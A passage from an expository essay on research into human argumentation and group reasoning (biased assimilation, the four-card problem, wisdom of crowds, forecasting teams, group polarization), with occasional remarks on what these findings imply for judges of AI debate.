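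In the fourth experiment, 151 French children aged about ten worked on three arithmetic problems. In one, they had to work out how many books are on a shelf if a girl's favourite is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. (The answer is 76, because adding the two numbers counts her favourite twice.) On this problem and a similar one, 14 of the 15 groups in which at least one child had the right answer settled on it, including 11 of the 12 in which the children who were right were not the most confident.

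The third problem was a version of the horse-trader puzzle with stamps. Only 8 of 13 groups settled on the correct answer, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who had done the sums correctly could not explain why buying the stamp back was not a loss.

Confidence had mattered more in several earlier studies. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that confidence shaped group preferences whether or not people were right, partly because a lone member who had the right answer but little confidence tended to keep quiet. Levin and Druyan found that confident children could persuade classmates of a wrong answer about motion.

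Trouche, Sander and Mercier offer two explanations. Some participants in multiple-choice experiments may have guessed the right answer, and nobody can defend a guess with a good argument. The children in Levin and Druyan's experiment lacked the physical concepts they needed, so the more sensible arguments may have favored the wrong answer. Both explanations are plausible, but they limit the claim that a good argument beats confidence to cases where someone understands the answer well enough to explain it, is willing to speak, and has listeners who know enough to follow. Trouche, Sander and Mercier chose problems that met these conditions, to find out what people are capable of.

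### Judging with an opinion already formed

There is long-standing evidence that people also judge arguments with a bias on subjects they feel more strongly about than Linda's marriage. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, selected 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

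The students rated how convincing each study was, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other −1.8. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. This is *biased assimilation*, in which people readily accept evidence for their own view and look for flaws in evidence against it. Both groups also said the exercise had strengthened their original opinion.

Guess and Coppock (2020) complicate the usual account by pointing out that when the students had seen only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported moving in the direction it pointed. After they read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and rebuttals, supporters reported becoming more favourable to capital punishment and opponents less favourable, whichever study they had read. The extra material may have given them more to argue with.

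Biased assimilation has held up well. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and found the same pattern. Supporters rated the two studies 4.00 and −0.10, and opponents rated them −1.54 and 0.68. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also found substantial biased assimilation across four studies. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) describes research on the energy debate in which readers rated an argument as more persuasive the more they already supported its conclusion.

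The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up less well. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock report that when later researchers instead measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence, none found the two camps moving apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that individuals sometimes become more extreme, but not often. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people different evidence, and both camps moved towards the position their evidence supported. So people can rate an opposing study poorly and still learn from it.

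More recent experiments separate the quality of an argument from the reader's agreement with it. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, for example that abortion should be legal. Participants then rated a 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Some arguments gave good evidence, some included evidence against their own conclusion, and some relied on a famous person's endorsement.

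People rated the good arguments 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above the appeals to authority. But ratings were about 1.95 points higher when people completely believed the conclusion than when they completely disbelieved it. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among 112 people, whose ratings differed by 1.2 points with belief and 0.68 with argument quality. These comparisons depend on the materials, because quality would have seemed more important if the bad arguments had been worse.

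*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. In one, the inconsistent arguments for the left-wing and right-wing positions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants preferred the version with the left-wing conclusion, and right-leaning participants preferred the other.

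### Mercier's reply

Mercier replies that people can reject a conclusion without misjudging the argument for it. Sarah can see that Martin's shorter commute counts in favour of Brooklyn and still prefer Soho, because her other reasons outweigh it. She will then probably produce counterarguments to justify herself. This helps in conversation, because Martin can answer them. If he cannot reply, her own arguments may leave her more convinced than before. The students who read about capital punishment were in that position, because nobody answered the objections they wrote down.

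This explains well why people keep their opinions. It explains the ratings less well, because Deans-Browne and colleagues asked how good each argument was, not whether it had changed anyone's mind. A different defence of the ratings is that someone with good grounds for believing a claim also has some reason to trust evidence for it and to suspect a flaw in evidence against it. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people's opinions can move apart even when they evaluate evidence without bias. But this defence can hardly cover people who rate the same sentences differently depending on the conclusion that follows them.

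Deans-Browne and colleagues found that, despite this bias, readers rated good arguments above bad ones by roughly the same margin whatever they believed. Michael Wolfe and Christopher Kurby's *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (2016) tested arguments about spanking and television violence. In its first experiment, people's beliefs likewise did not predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones. Readers who agree with a conclusion seem to rate every argument for it somewhat higher, good or bad. These results don't show the deep bias against good reasons that Mercier and Sperber said would refute their theory, but they do show that people's judgments of arguments are not fully objective.

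Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that the puzzles gave such a different result because the argument about Linda is short and conclusive, so people may see that it is right before they begin to look for objections. They say that this explanation needs testing with other arguments. If it is correct, people judge arguments best when they can find nothing to object to, which is rarely the case with arguments about capital punishment or a father's care.

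### Arguments from equals

In most of the experiments that favour the theory, the puzzle had one right answer, and the arguments were written by participants like those who read them. It was therefore easy to tell who had judged well, but the arguments for wrong answers were honest mistakes. One was, in effect, that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents. Across the tests with written arguments, people gave up a right answer in only one of 105 cases, but they had already solved the problem, and the arguments against their answer were mostly mistakes of this kind. A judge in an AI debate often hasn't solved the problem, and the system defending the wrong answer may be much better at arguing than she is.

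A 1999 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, which Trouche, Sander and Mercier discuss, comes a little closer to that situation. Stanovich and West themselves wrote arguments for both sides of a series of reasoning problems. On most of the problems, more people moved towards the answer that experts regard as correct than away from it. But experts had long disagreed about how to combine a general statistic with evidence about a particular case, and on problems of that kind the arguments for the expert answer were no more convincing than those against it.

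## Experiments on groups solving problems with demonstrable answers

In a group, someone who doubts an argument can raise the doubt and hear a reply, which she can't do with a printed argument. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange. The best-known result in favour of their theory comes from a group experiment in David Moshman and Molly Geil's 1998 paper, *Collaborative Reasoning*. The paper appeared 13 years before Mercier and Sperber's main article, so Moshman and Geil could not have designed the experiment to suit the theory.

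Moshman and Geil gave the four-card problem to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and the rest formed 20 groups of five or six, each of which had to agree on an answer. Half the groups began discussing the problem immediately, and in the other half each member first tried it alone. Only 3 of the 32 people working alone (9%) picked the right two cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75%). Seven of the ten groups that began talking immediately succeeded, as did eight of the ten whose members had tried the problem first, so later papers quote success rates from 70% to 80%.

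Both percentages are imprecise because the samples were small. The 95% confidence intervals are 2% to 25% for individuals and 51% to 91% for groups. These are far enough apart that the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Later experiments with the same problem found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), 9% were right alone and 50% in groups. In an experiment that Mercier and three co-authors ran in Japan, 20% were right alone and 63% in groups.

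### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what has to be true before a member with the right answer can prove it to the others. They gave four conditions:

1. The members agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic, in which the problem has an answer.
2. They have enough information to work the answer out.
3. The members who are wrong know enough about the system to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
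4. The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate the answer to the others.

For most adults, the four-card problem meets all of these conditions. The rule and the cards supply the information needed to solve it, and once somebody points out that a D behind the 7 would break the rule, the others can see that it would.

In some of the failures described earlier, the group did not meet one of these conditions. The Swiss group that raised the case of a widower did not agree on the concepts, and the children whom confident classmates misled about motion did not meet the third condition. So whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the people and the time they have, as well as on the problem. The Linda puzzle has a demonstrable answer for a group of students, but perhaps not for six-year-olds, or for students who have thirty seconds to discuss it.

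In an AI debate, the judge takes the place of the group members who don't have the answer. If one of the two systems defends the right answer, nobody has to discover it, and if the question meets all four conditions, the judge should nearly always recognise it. Her position is harder than theirs in one respect, because a debater with the wrong answer goes on defending it to the end, whereas a student who sees the point about the 7 usually stops defending the 3 and may even help explain the point to the others.

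### How often a group should succeed

Laughlin also compared rules a group might use to combine its members' answers into one. Under "truth wins", the group answers correctly if at least one member has the correct answer. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must have it, and under majority rule, most of the group must. Massolo and Traversi summarise this research as showing that the more demonstrable the answer is, the fewer members need to find it on their own for the group to get it right.

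The rules predict very different results. Suppose that each person independently has probability *p* of solving a problem alone. The probability that all *n* members of a group fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the group needs two solvers, we also subtract the probability of exactly one, which is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). For groups of five, these formulas give the following success rates.

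| Chance of solving the problem alone | One solver is enough | Two solvers needed | Three solvers needed (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 38% | 7% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 50% |

On hard problems, then, a group's success depends almost entirely on whether a lone member with the right answer can persuade the rest. If 20% of people can find the answer, a group that listens to its one solver will succeed about twelve times as often as a group that votes, and the voting group would do worse than a person working alone.

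The table also gives a fairer standard for judging group results. A group of five has five chances to include somebody who solves the problem, so it should beat the average person even if the discussion produces no new ideas. We should therefore compare Moshman and Geil's 75% with the truth-wins predictions of 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six, rather than with the individual rate of 9%. On this basis, about 8 of their 20 groups should have succeeded, and 15 did. Even in those 8, most members would have had to give up their own answer for one person's.

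Moshman and Geil would have needed groups of 15 for truth wins alone to raise the success rate from 9% to 75%. The rise from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu's experiment would have taken groups of seven or eight. The Japanese result is easier to explain, because with an individual success rate of 20%, truth wins predicts 59% for groups of four and 67% for groups of five.

These calculations depend heavily on the individual success rate, which is their least certain number. Trouche and colleagues put it at 10% to 20% for Moshman and Geil's students. If it was 20%, truth wins would predict 74% for groups of six, which would account for almost all of the groups' success. But the usual rate for this problem is about 10%, so the groups more likely did something beyond adopting their best member's answer.

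### Building an answer together

More direct evidence of this comes from groups where nobody had the right answer at first. Massolo and Traversi note that some of these groups solved the problem in Moshman and Geil's experiment. *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan* (Boku, Yama and Mercier, 2018) describes an experiment in which most groups without a correct member still found the answer. Boku and colleagues contrast this with results from Western countries, though Moshman and Geil's groups suggest that the contrast is not sharp.

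Suppose that in one such group Anna picks the D and the 3, Ben picks only the D, and Clara picks the D, the 3 and the 7. Ben points out that nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule, so the other two drop it. Clara then explains that she chose the 7 because a D on its back would break the rule, which the others hadn't considered. They settle on the correct answer, the D and the 7, though all three were wrong at first.

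A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the problem requires two insights, that the 3 is irrelevant and that the 7 matters, and each person has a 30% chance of having each one, independently of the other. Then 9% of people will have both and solve the problem alone. In a group of five, each insight has an 83% chance of occurring to at least one person, so 69% of groups will have both among their members. For groups of six, the figure is 78%. The real proportions are surely different, and real groups will sometimes ignore an insight. But the success rate could rise from 9% to 75% just because people share insights they already had before the discussion.

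This agrees with what Mercier says about classrooms, where argument mostly spreads and combines insights that different students already have. Students sometimes reach a solution none of them would have found alone, but only if somebody has first given them the concepts it requires.

Groups also seem better at using a hint. In *Falsification cueing in collective reasoning*, Augustinova (2008) gave people working on the four-card problem a cue to think about what would show the rule to be false. The cue helped only the groups. Perhaps a person alone reads the hint and then goes back to defending the 3, whereas a group needs only one member to take the hint seriously and ask the others about the 7.

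Even pairs do better than individuals. *Why is dialogical solving of a logical problem more effective* (2011) compared 59 psychology students who worked alone on an abstract version of the four-card problem with another 64 who worked in pairs while the researchers recorded their conversations. If truth wins, meaning a pair succeeds whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone, pairing raises a success rate of 9% only to 17%. Pairs are therefore useful for studying the effects of the conversation itself.

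### Copying, extra time and feedback

A group that hands in the right answer might contain one person who understands it and four who accepted it without understanding it. The group would still count as successful, but its success would be poor evidence that people are good at judging arguments.

Simple conformity is an unlikely explanation, because most members start out wrong on these problems, so majority pressure would favour the wrong answer. Moshman and Geil concluded that their groups had reasoned together and had not just imitated someone or given in to pressure. Copying a member who seems clever is a more serious possibility. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested it in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* by comparing large groups that could discuss a reasoning problem with groups whose members could only show one another their answers. The surprising right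 answer spread through the groups that could argue, but spread little or not at all through the others.

Researchers can also check whether people learned anything from a discussion by giving them a new problem to solve alone. When Trouche and colleagues did this after the discussions of the Linda puzzle and the children's arithmetic problems, many participants solved new problems that looked different but had the same structure. Trouche and colleagues point out that this result is predicted only by the explanation that arguments persuaded people. Someone who adopted an answer because the person giving it sounded sure would have nothing to apply to the next problem. Boku and colleagues also retested their participants after a delay and found that the gains had lasted.

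A person can pass such a test without full understanding. On the four-card problem, for example, she could memorise that the answer is always the letter in the rule and the number missing from it. She would have learned a method, which is more than copying, but it may not help her with a familiar-looking problem that has a different structure. Trouche and colleagues reduced this risk by asking people to justify their answers and checking whether the justifications made sense.

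Groups may also do better because they spend more time on the problem or try it twice. A second try alone does not seem to help much. In the experiments on selective laziness, people who went back to each problem to explain their answer scored no better than before, and most of Moshman and Geil's groups succeeded even when their members had not tried the problem beforehand. The effect of time is harder to separate from that of discussion. People working alone can usually take as long as they like, as they could in Massolo and Traversi's experiments, but someone satisfied with a wrong answer has no reason to continue. Disagreement in a group keeps its members working on the problem. If groups think for longer because their members disagree, the extra time is part of how argument helps, as the argumentative theory would predict.

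Argument is apparently not the only way to spread a right answer. Maciejovsky and Budescu compared groups that discussed the four-card problem face to face with people in competitive auctions, where incentives conflicted. People learned as much from the auctions as from discussion, and what they learned carried over to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute the gains to people seeing what their choices earned them and to the auction or discussion pooling what different people knew.

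This experiment is consistent with Mercier's condition that people who argue must share an interest in being right, because the bidders don't have to persuade one another. Each of them profits from being right, and the others can learn from the results, whatever anyone's motives are. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether rivals would accept one another's arguments. An auction also needs somebody who knows the answer and can pay people for finding it. Nobody could run such an auction for the daughter who is deciding about her father's care, though she could still hear arguments.

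According to Mercier, studies that varied how much group members could interact, or analysed what they said, found that exchanging arguments was critical to the improvement. In schools, group work helps mostly with tasks that give pupils something to argue about, such as solving problems, and less with tasks like reading words. If the gains came from being with others or from motivation, they should appear in both kinds of task.

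### Japan, Guatemala and young children

Most of this research used students in Western countries, who may be unusually comfortable contradicting one another. If people argue well in groups only because their schools or culture taught them to, the results are weaker evidence about how reasoning evolved.

Researchers chose Japan as a test because many cultural psychologists expected people there to avoid open disagreement. The rise from 20% to 63% came from the first experiment. Boku and colleagues then designed a more careful one, in which people tried a problem alone, discussed it in small groups, and then worked alone two more times. Every group with at least one correct member agreed on that member's answer, as the "truth wins" model predicts.

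Schooling and wealth are harder to rule out as explanations for the Japanese results. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues, 2016) reports the same improvement in groups in two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala. It also reports the two tendencies that the argumentative theory uses to explain the improvement: people who reasoned alone showed myside bias, and arguments for the right answer persuaded them more often than arguments for a wrong one. This is good evidence that people don't need a modern Western education to benefit from discussion. Mercier was an author of both the Japanese and the Guatemalan studies, though, so more studies by researchers with no stake in the theory would be useful.

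*Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* concludes that even young children have rudimentary argument skills and gain from reasoning together. The review answers the suggestion that people learn the link between reasoning and argument entirely from others. Mercier reports improvements after discussion among both five-year-olds and ten-year-olds. This evidence makes it unlikely that people acquire the ability mainly through formal lessons in logic. It can't show that the ability is inherited, because five-year-olds have already had several years to learn from the people around them.

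### How much people expect from discussion

Few people seem to expect gains of this size. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies in which people solved the four-card problem and estimated how many others would succeed alone and in groups. Participants included Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much better groups would do, even after learning the right answer or working on the problem in a group.

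Part of the explanation may be that people are too optimistic about individuals. Frederick's respondents guessed that most people would solve the bat-and-ball problem, and anyone who believes that will think groups have little room to improve. The psychologists of reasoning had less excuse, since low scores on the four-card problem are among the best-known findings in their field.

Mercier and colleagues worry that these mistaken expectations keep people from making good use of institutions that rely on discussion, from work teams to deliberative assemblies. The worry is reasonable, but they chose a problem on which discussion helps enormously, and the gains on other logical problems are often smaller.

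### When one member is right and the group is wrong

In a later chapter on argument as collaborative reasoning, Moshman writes that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less. Even among problems with right answers, some favour a lone solver much less than Wason's four-card selection task does.

In one kind of problem, people look for a general rule that fits a series of examples. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on such problems. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at rejecting rules that the evidence had ruled out, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct rule. The difference makes sense because a wrong rule is easier to refute than the correct rule is to prove. If the examples are playing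 cards and somebody proposes that only red ones fit the rule, a single black card that fits refutes her. If she proposes the correct rule, she can show that it fits every card so far, but other rules may fit those cards equally well, so she may need a supporter before the group accepts hers.

Syllogisms ought to be easier, because logic settles whether each one is valid. In their first study, Massolo and colleagues gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentine students, about half of whom worked in groups of three to five. Groups judged an average of 6.07 correctly, and individuals 5.70. Groups were better at recognising valid arguments (81% against 68%) but did no better on invalid ones (70% against 74%).

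Groups had the most trouble with invalid arguments that have believable conclusions. In one example, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because both premises could hold even if every writer were a famous woman. Groups got about half of these problems right, and individuals about 61%. Massolo and colleagues suggest that when people believe a conclusion, they look for a way to make the argument work, and a group is more likely to find one. The argumentative theory predicts a similar result, since nobody in the group has a reason to object.

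Massolo and Traversi then asked which rule best describes how such groups reach their answers. Their first study concerns 115 students, apparently the same ones as in the second study of the 2024 paper. The students were right 71% of the time alone and 78% in groups. Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" describes the groups best, because no group answered correctly unless at least one member had been right beforehand. But when exactly one member had been right, the group answered correctly only 27% of the time.

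That figure is hard to reconcile with truth wins, which predicts a figure close to 100%. When people are right 71% of the time, nearly every group of five will include somebody who is right, so truth wins will seem to fit whenever the group succeeds. A better test compares the groups' results with what each rule predicts from the students' individual scores on the four types of syllogism. Truth wins predicts that groups of five would be right about 99% of the time, and a simple vote predicts about 80%. The groups were right 78% of the time, no better than a simple vote would predict.

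This doesn't mean that they heard good arguments and ignored them. With only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid", many of the students who were right alone must have been guessing, and a lucky guesser can't show the others why the answer is right, as the fourth of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions requires. Other students may have sensed that an argument was invalid without knowing how to prove it. Proving this means describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, which few people without training in logic would think of doing.

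In a second study, Massolo and Traversi kept the same logical forms and changed the subject to abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020 after a heated public debate. The 111 students were right 67% of the time alone and 77% in groups, so discussion helped here too. But majority rule now described 48% of the groups' correct answers, while "truth wins" described only 21%. On invalid arguments for conclusions that the students rejected, groups did worse than individuals (65% correct versus 77%).

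Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have tried to win one another over to a position on abortion instead of discussing the logic, though they call this highly speculative. But 92% of the students supported abortion rights, and 17 of the 25 groups had no opponents to win over. In these groups, everyone may have liked the same conclusions and seen little reason to examine the arguments for them. Whichever explanation is right, the students seem to have relied more on the majority when they had moral opinions on the subject, even though the validity of a syllogism about abortion is as demonstrable as that of one about actresses.

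## Group discussion of estimates, forecasts and policy

A student who sees that a syllogism is invalid can, in principle, prove it to the rest of the group. When a group has to guess how many lifts the Empire State Building has, or whether a prime minister will resign by January, nobody in the room can prove the answer, but they can look it up or wait to find out. Policy questions are even harder to settle, because people may still disagree about whether a government chose well long after it has acted.

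### The case for averaging without discussion

Instead of discussing a numerical question, a group can simply have each member write down an estimate alone and then average the estimates. The average is often surprisingly accurate because guesses that are too high partly cancel out guesses that are too low. Psychologists call this effect the wisdom of crowds.

Suppose the true value is *T*, the members' estimates are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and their average is *m*. Then

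average of (*x*ᵢ − *T*)² = (*m* − *T*)² + average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

Each member's error, *x*ᵢ − *T*, equals (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *T*). When these errors are squared and averaged over the group, the cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of their average estimate plus the variance of their estimates, which measures how widely they differ.

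Discussion can make a group's members more accurate without improving their average. If the truth is 145 and three people guess 65, 145 and 225, their average is already correct. Discussion might move their guesses to 125, 145 and 165, which makes two of them more accurate but leaves the average unchanged. If the truth is 73 and they guess 20, 30 and 40, averaging doesn't help because all three guesses are too low, and they need someone to give them a reason to go higher.

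The usual worry is that people who talk will copy one another, so their errors no longer cancel. Lorenz and colleagues found some support for this in 2011, when they showed people in groups of 12 the group's average estimate and let them revise their own. Individuals became more accurate, but their answers became less diverse. However, the participants saw only a number, without any reasons for it.

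### Estimates after discussion

In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested discussion in much larger groups than usual. They recruited 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns and seated them in 33 groups of about 20 to over 200 people. Everyone thought about one problem in silence for five minutes, then discussed it with their neighbours, writing down an answer every minute.

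Some groups estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, which is 73. Nearly everyone's first guess was too low. During the discussion the average individual error fell from 55 to 48, and in all six groups the group's average also moved closer to the truth. Other groups estimated the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup, which was 145. The average individual error fell much further, from 96 to 52, but two groups' averages got better and two got worse. People's guesses had moved closer together without shifting in one direction.

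No group stayed silent throughout, which would have been the best comparison. But estimates did not improve during the silent minutes, so extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gains. In nine of the ten groups, people moved further towards the correct answer than towards the group's initial average, so they weren't simply converging on that average.

Mercier and Claidière also gave some groups ethical questions, such as how much compensation a worker should get for losing a little finger. They used these as a control because they did not expect discussion to have any systematic effect on the answers, and they drew no strong conclusions from the results. Their expectation is notable because Mercier is one of the argumentative theory's founders.

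The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked the audience eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and allowed 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. Many answer sheets were missing, so the main analysis covers the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data.

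The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Individuals' errors fell by 31% after discussion. When people revised their answers to the other four questions without discussion, the error of the averages fell by less than 3%.

Yet a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' initial guesses. Navajas and colleagues explain the difference by noting that members of the same group came to agree more, while the groups moved further apart. The groups' answers were also less biased, meaning less likely to err in a common direction.

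An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The expected squared error of an average of *k* groups is the square of their shared bias plus 1/*k* of the variance between groups. Suppose the bias is 10 and the variance between group averages is 100 without discussion. Suppose also that discussion cuts the bias to 6 but raises the variance to 164.

| Number of groups averaged | Squared error without discussion | Squared error with discussion |
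|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 125 | 77 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 36 |

A single group gains nothing from discussion, but the combined estimate of four groups that have each talked is more accurate than that of a crowd of any size that has not, because adding people removes only the errors that differ between them. Somebody who takes part in one discussion therefore has less reason to trust its outcome than somebody who can compare several independent ones. The same reasoning supports using panels of judges after an AI debate.

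### What people do when they discuss a number

A group might reach a better number without exchanging any arguments, for example by ignoring the most extreme guess. Navajas and colleagues tested seven rules of this kind, and the real groups were more accurate than all of them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, who said afterwards that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. People do not always accurately report how they reached a decision, so records of the conversations are better evidence.

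Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, obtained such records by having 125 groups of four hold their discussions in online chatrooms. A single group's agreed answer tended to be more accurate than the simple average of the members' initial guesses. The average errors were 0.72 and 1.18 respectively, on a scale that makes errors on different questions comparable.

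Ten trained raters read the conversations and found two main ways of reaching agreement. Some groups compared their initial guesses and settled on something in between. Others broke the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, they might compare it to a 100-storey building with storeys about 3.5 metres high, which gives 350 metres. Groups that did more of this made smaller errors, even though their initial guesses were no better. The correlation was weak (−0.20).

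In a follow-up experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned some of 60 groups to break problems down and others to combine their initial guesses. The groups that broke problems down were more accurate, by a standardised effect of 0.26, which Stafford describes as small to medium in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. People who broke problems down alone did not benefit as much, even when the researchers averaged their answers.

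This fits the argumentative theory well and suggests why argument can help when nobody can prove the answer. A listener can't verify that the tower is 350 metres high, but she can object that a storey is nearer three metres than five. Breaking the problem down gives her smaller claims, some of which she can check.

When group members do not check one another's reasons, they may rely on confidence instead. *Wise teamwork* (2021) examined 969 face-to-face discussions to find out when talking beats averaging the members' initial answers. To predict whether discussion would help, the researchers looked at whether the members with better initial answers were also more confident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, they explained that in some groups the people who knew least were the most sure of themselves.

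### Forecasting teams

Forecasts are a harder test than trivia because nobody can know the answer yet. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until each question closed.

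The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it occurs, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't occur, the score is 1.62. A person who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, or to join an online team of up to 25 people who could exchange reasons and criticism. The table gives average scores for people with no training in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

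| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped only a little, while belonging to a team helped considerably, especially the longer a question had been open. But team members also shared news articles, and the researchers coached them in how to work together, so argument can't explain all of the advantage. Teams also didn't always do better. Before a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer in December 2011, trained teams were slightly more confident than untrained individuals that no such fatal clash would occur, and they scored worse.

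These scores are for individual forecasters, so they don't show that a team beats the averaged forecasts of people working alone. A later analysis by Satopää and colleagues, which Entropic Thoughts summarises, split the teams' advantage into better information, less bias and less noise (random scatter). The reduction in noise accounted for about three times as much of the improvement as either of the other two. Since averaging also reduces noise, a group could probably have got much of the benefit without talking.

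*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares methods of combining forecasts from the same tournament. Prices in a prediction market, where people bet on events, were more accurate than a simple average of the other participants' forecasts. But team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. According to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, this combination of teams and statistics produced the best forecasts. *Democratic Forecast* (2022) reports that small discussion groups predicted events better than individuals or crowds. So forecasting seems to work best when people argue in small groups and somebody else combines the results.

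### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

The forecasters wanted a good score and eventually learned whether they had been right. People who discuss policy often have neither that incentive nor that feedback. When they also agree with one another from the start, discussion tends to make their views more extreme, which social psychologists call *group polarization*.

Suppose five residents on a committee all mildly favour closing their street to cars. One wants her children to be safe, another wants less noise, and a third wants café tables outside. Each has looked mainly for reasons to support the closure. When they talk, each hears several new reasons for it, and nobody mentions the shopkeeper who needs deliveries. Nobody looks for flaws in the reasons, since everyone likes the conclusion. It is sensible for each resident to become more confident after hearing new points in favour,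 but they make the mistake of forgetting that nobody was looking for points against.

Mercier and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who studies democratic deliberation, give this explanation of polarization in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012). They add that people who agree rarely have much reason to argue, so discussions among them often take place only because an experimenter or a judge has asked for them. They expect groups to become less extreme when members start on different sides, and cite laboratory experiments and studies of political discussion in which this happened. In one study by Kasper Hansen, people who talked about an issue with family and friends learned more facts that supported their own position. When they met people who disagreed with them at an organised weekend, they learned more facts that supported the other side.

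The theory fits this pattern but did not predict it. Psychologists had reviewed group polarization by 1976, and experiments had shown divided groups moving closer together by 1978, more than 30 years before Mercier and Sperber's main article. Any theory in which people respond to the arguments they hear would predict much the same pattern. A rival explanation does not require arguments at all. When people discover that the others favour the closure more strongly than they had thought, they may raise their own support to keep up. Group polarization is therefore compatible with the argumentative theory but is weak evidence for it.

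### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also fail because the decisive facts are scattered among their members. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose between candidates for student president after giving each member only some of the facts. Such a problem is called a *hidden profile* if the best option looks inferior to each member but would look superior to anyone with all the facts.

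Suppose three siblings are choosing between two care homes. Elm House has six advantages and Oakfield has four. All three siblings know Oakfield's four advantages, but knowledge of Elm House's six is split among them, so each knows only two. Each therefore counts four advantages for Oakfield and two for Elm House, and arrives at the meeting preferring the worse home.

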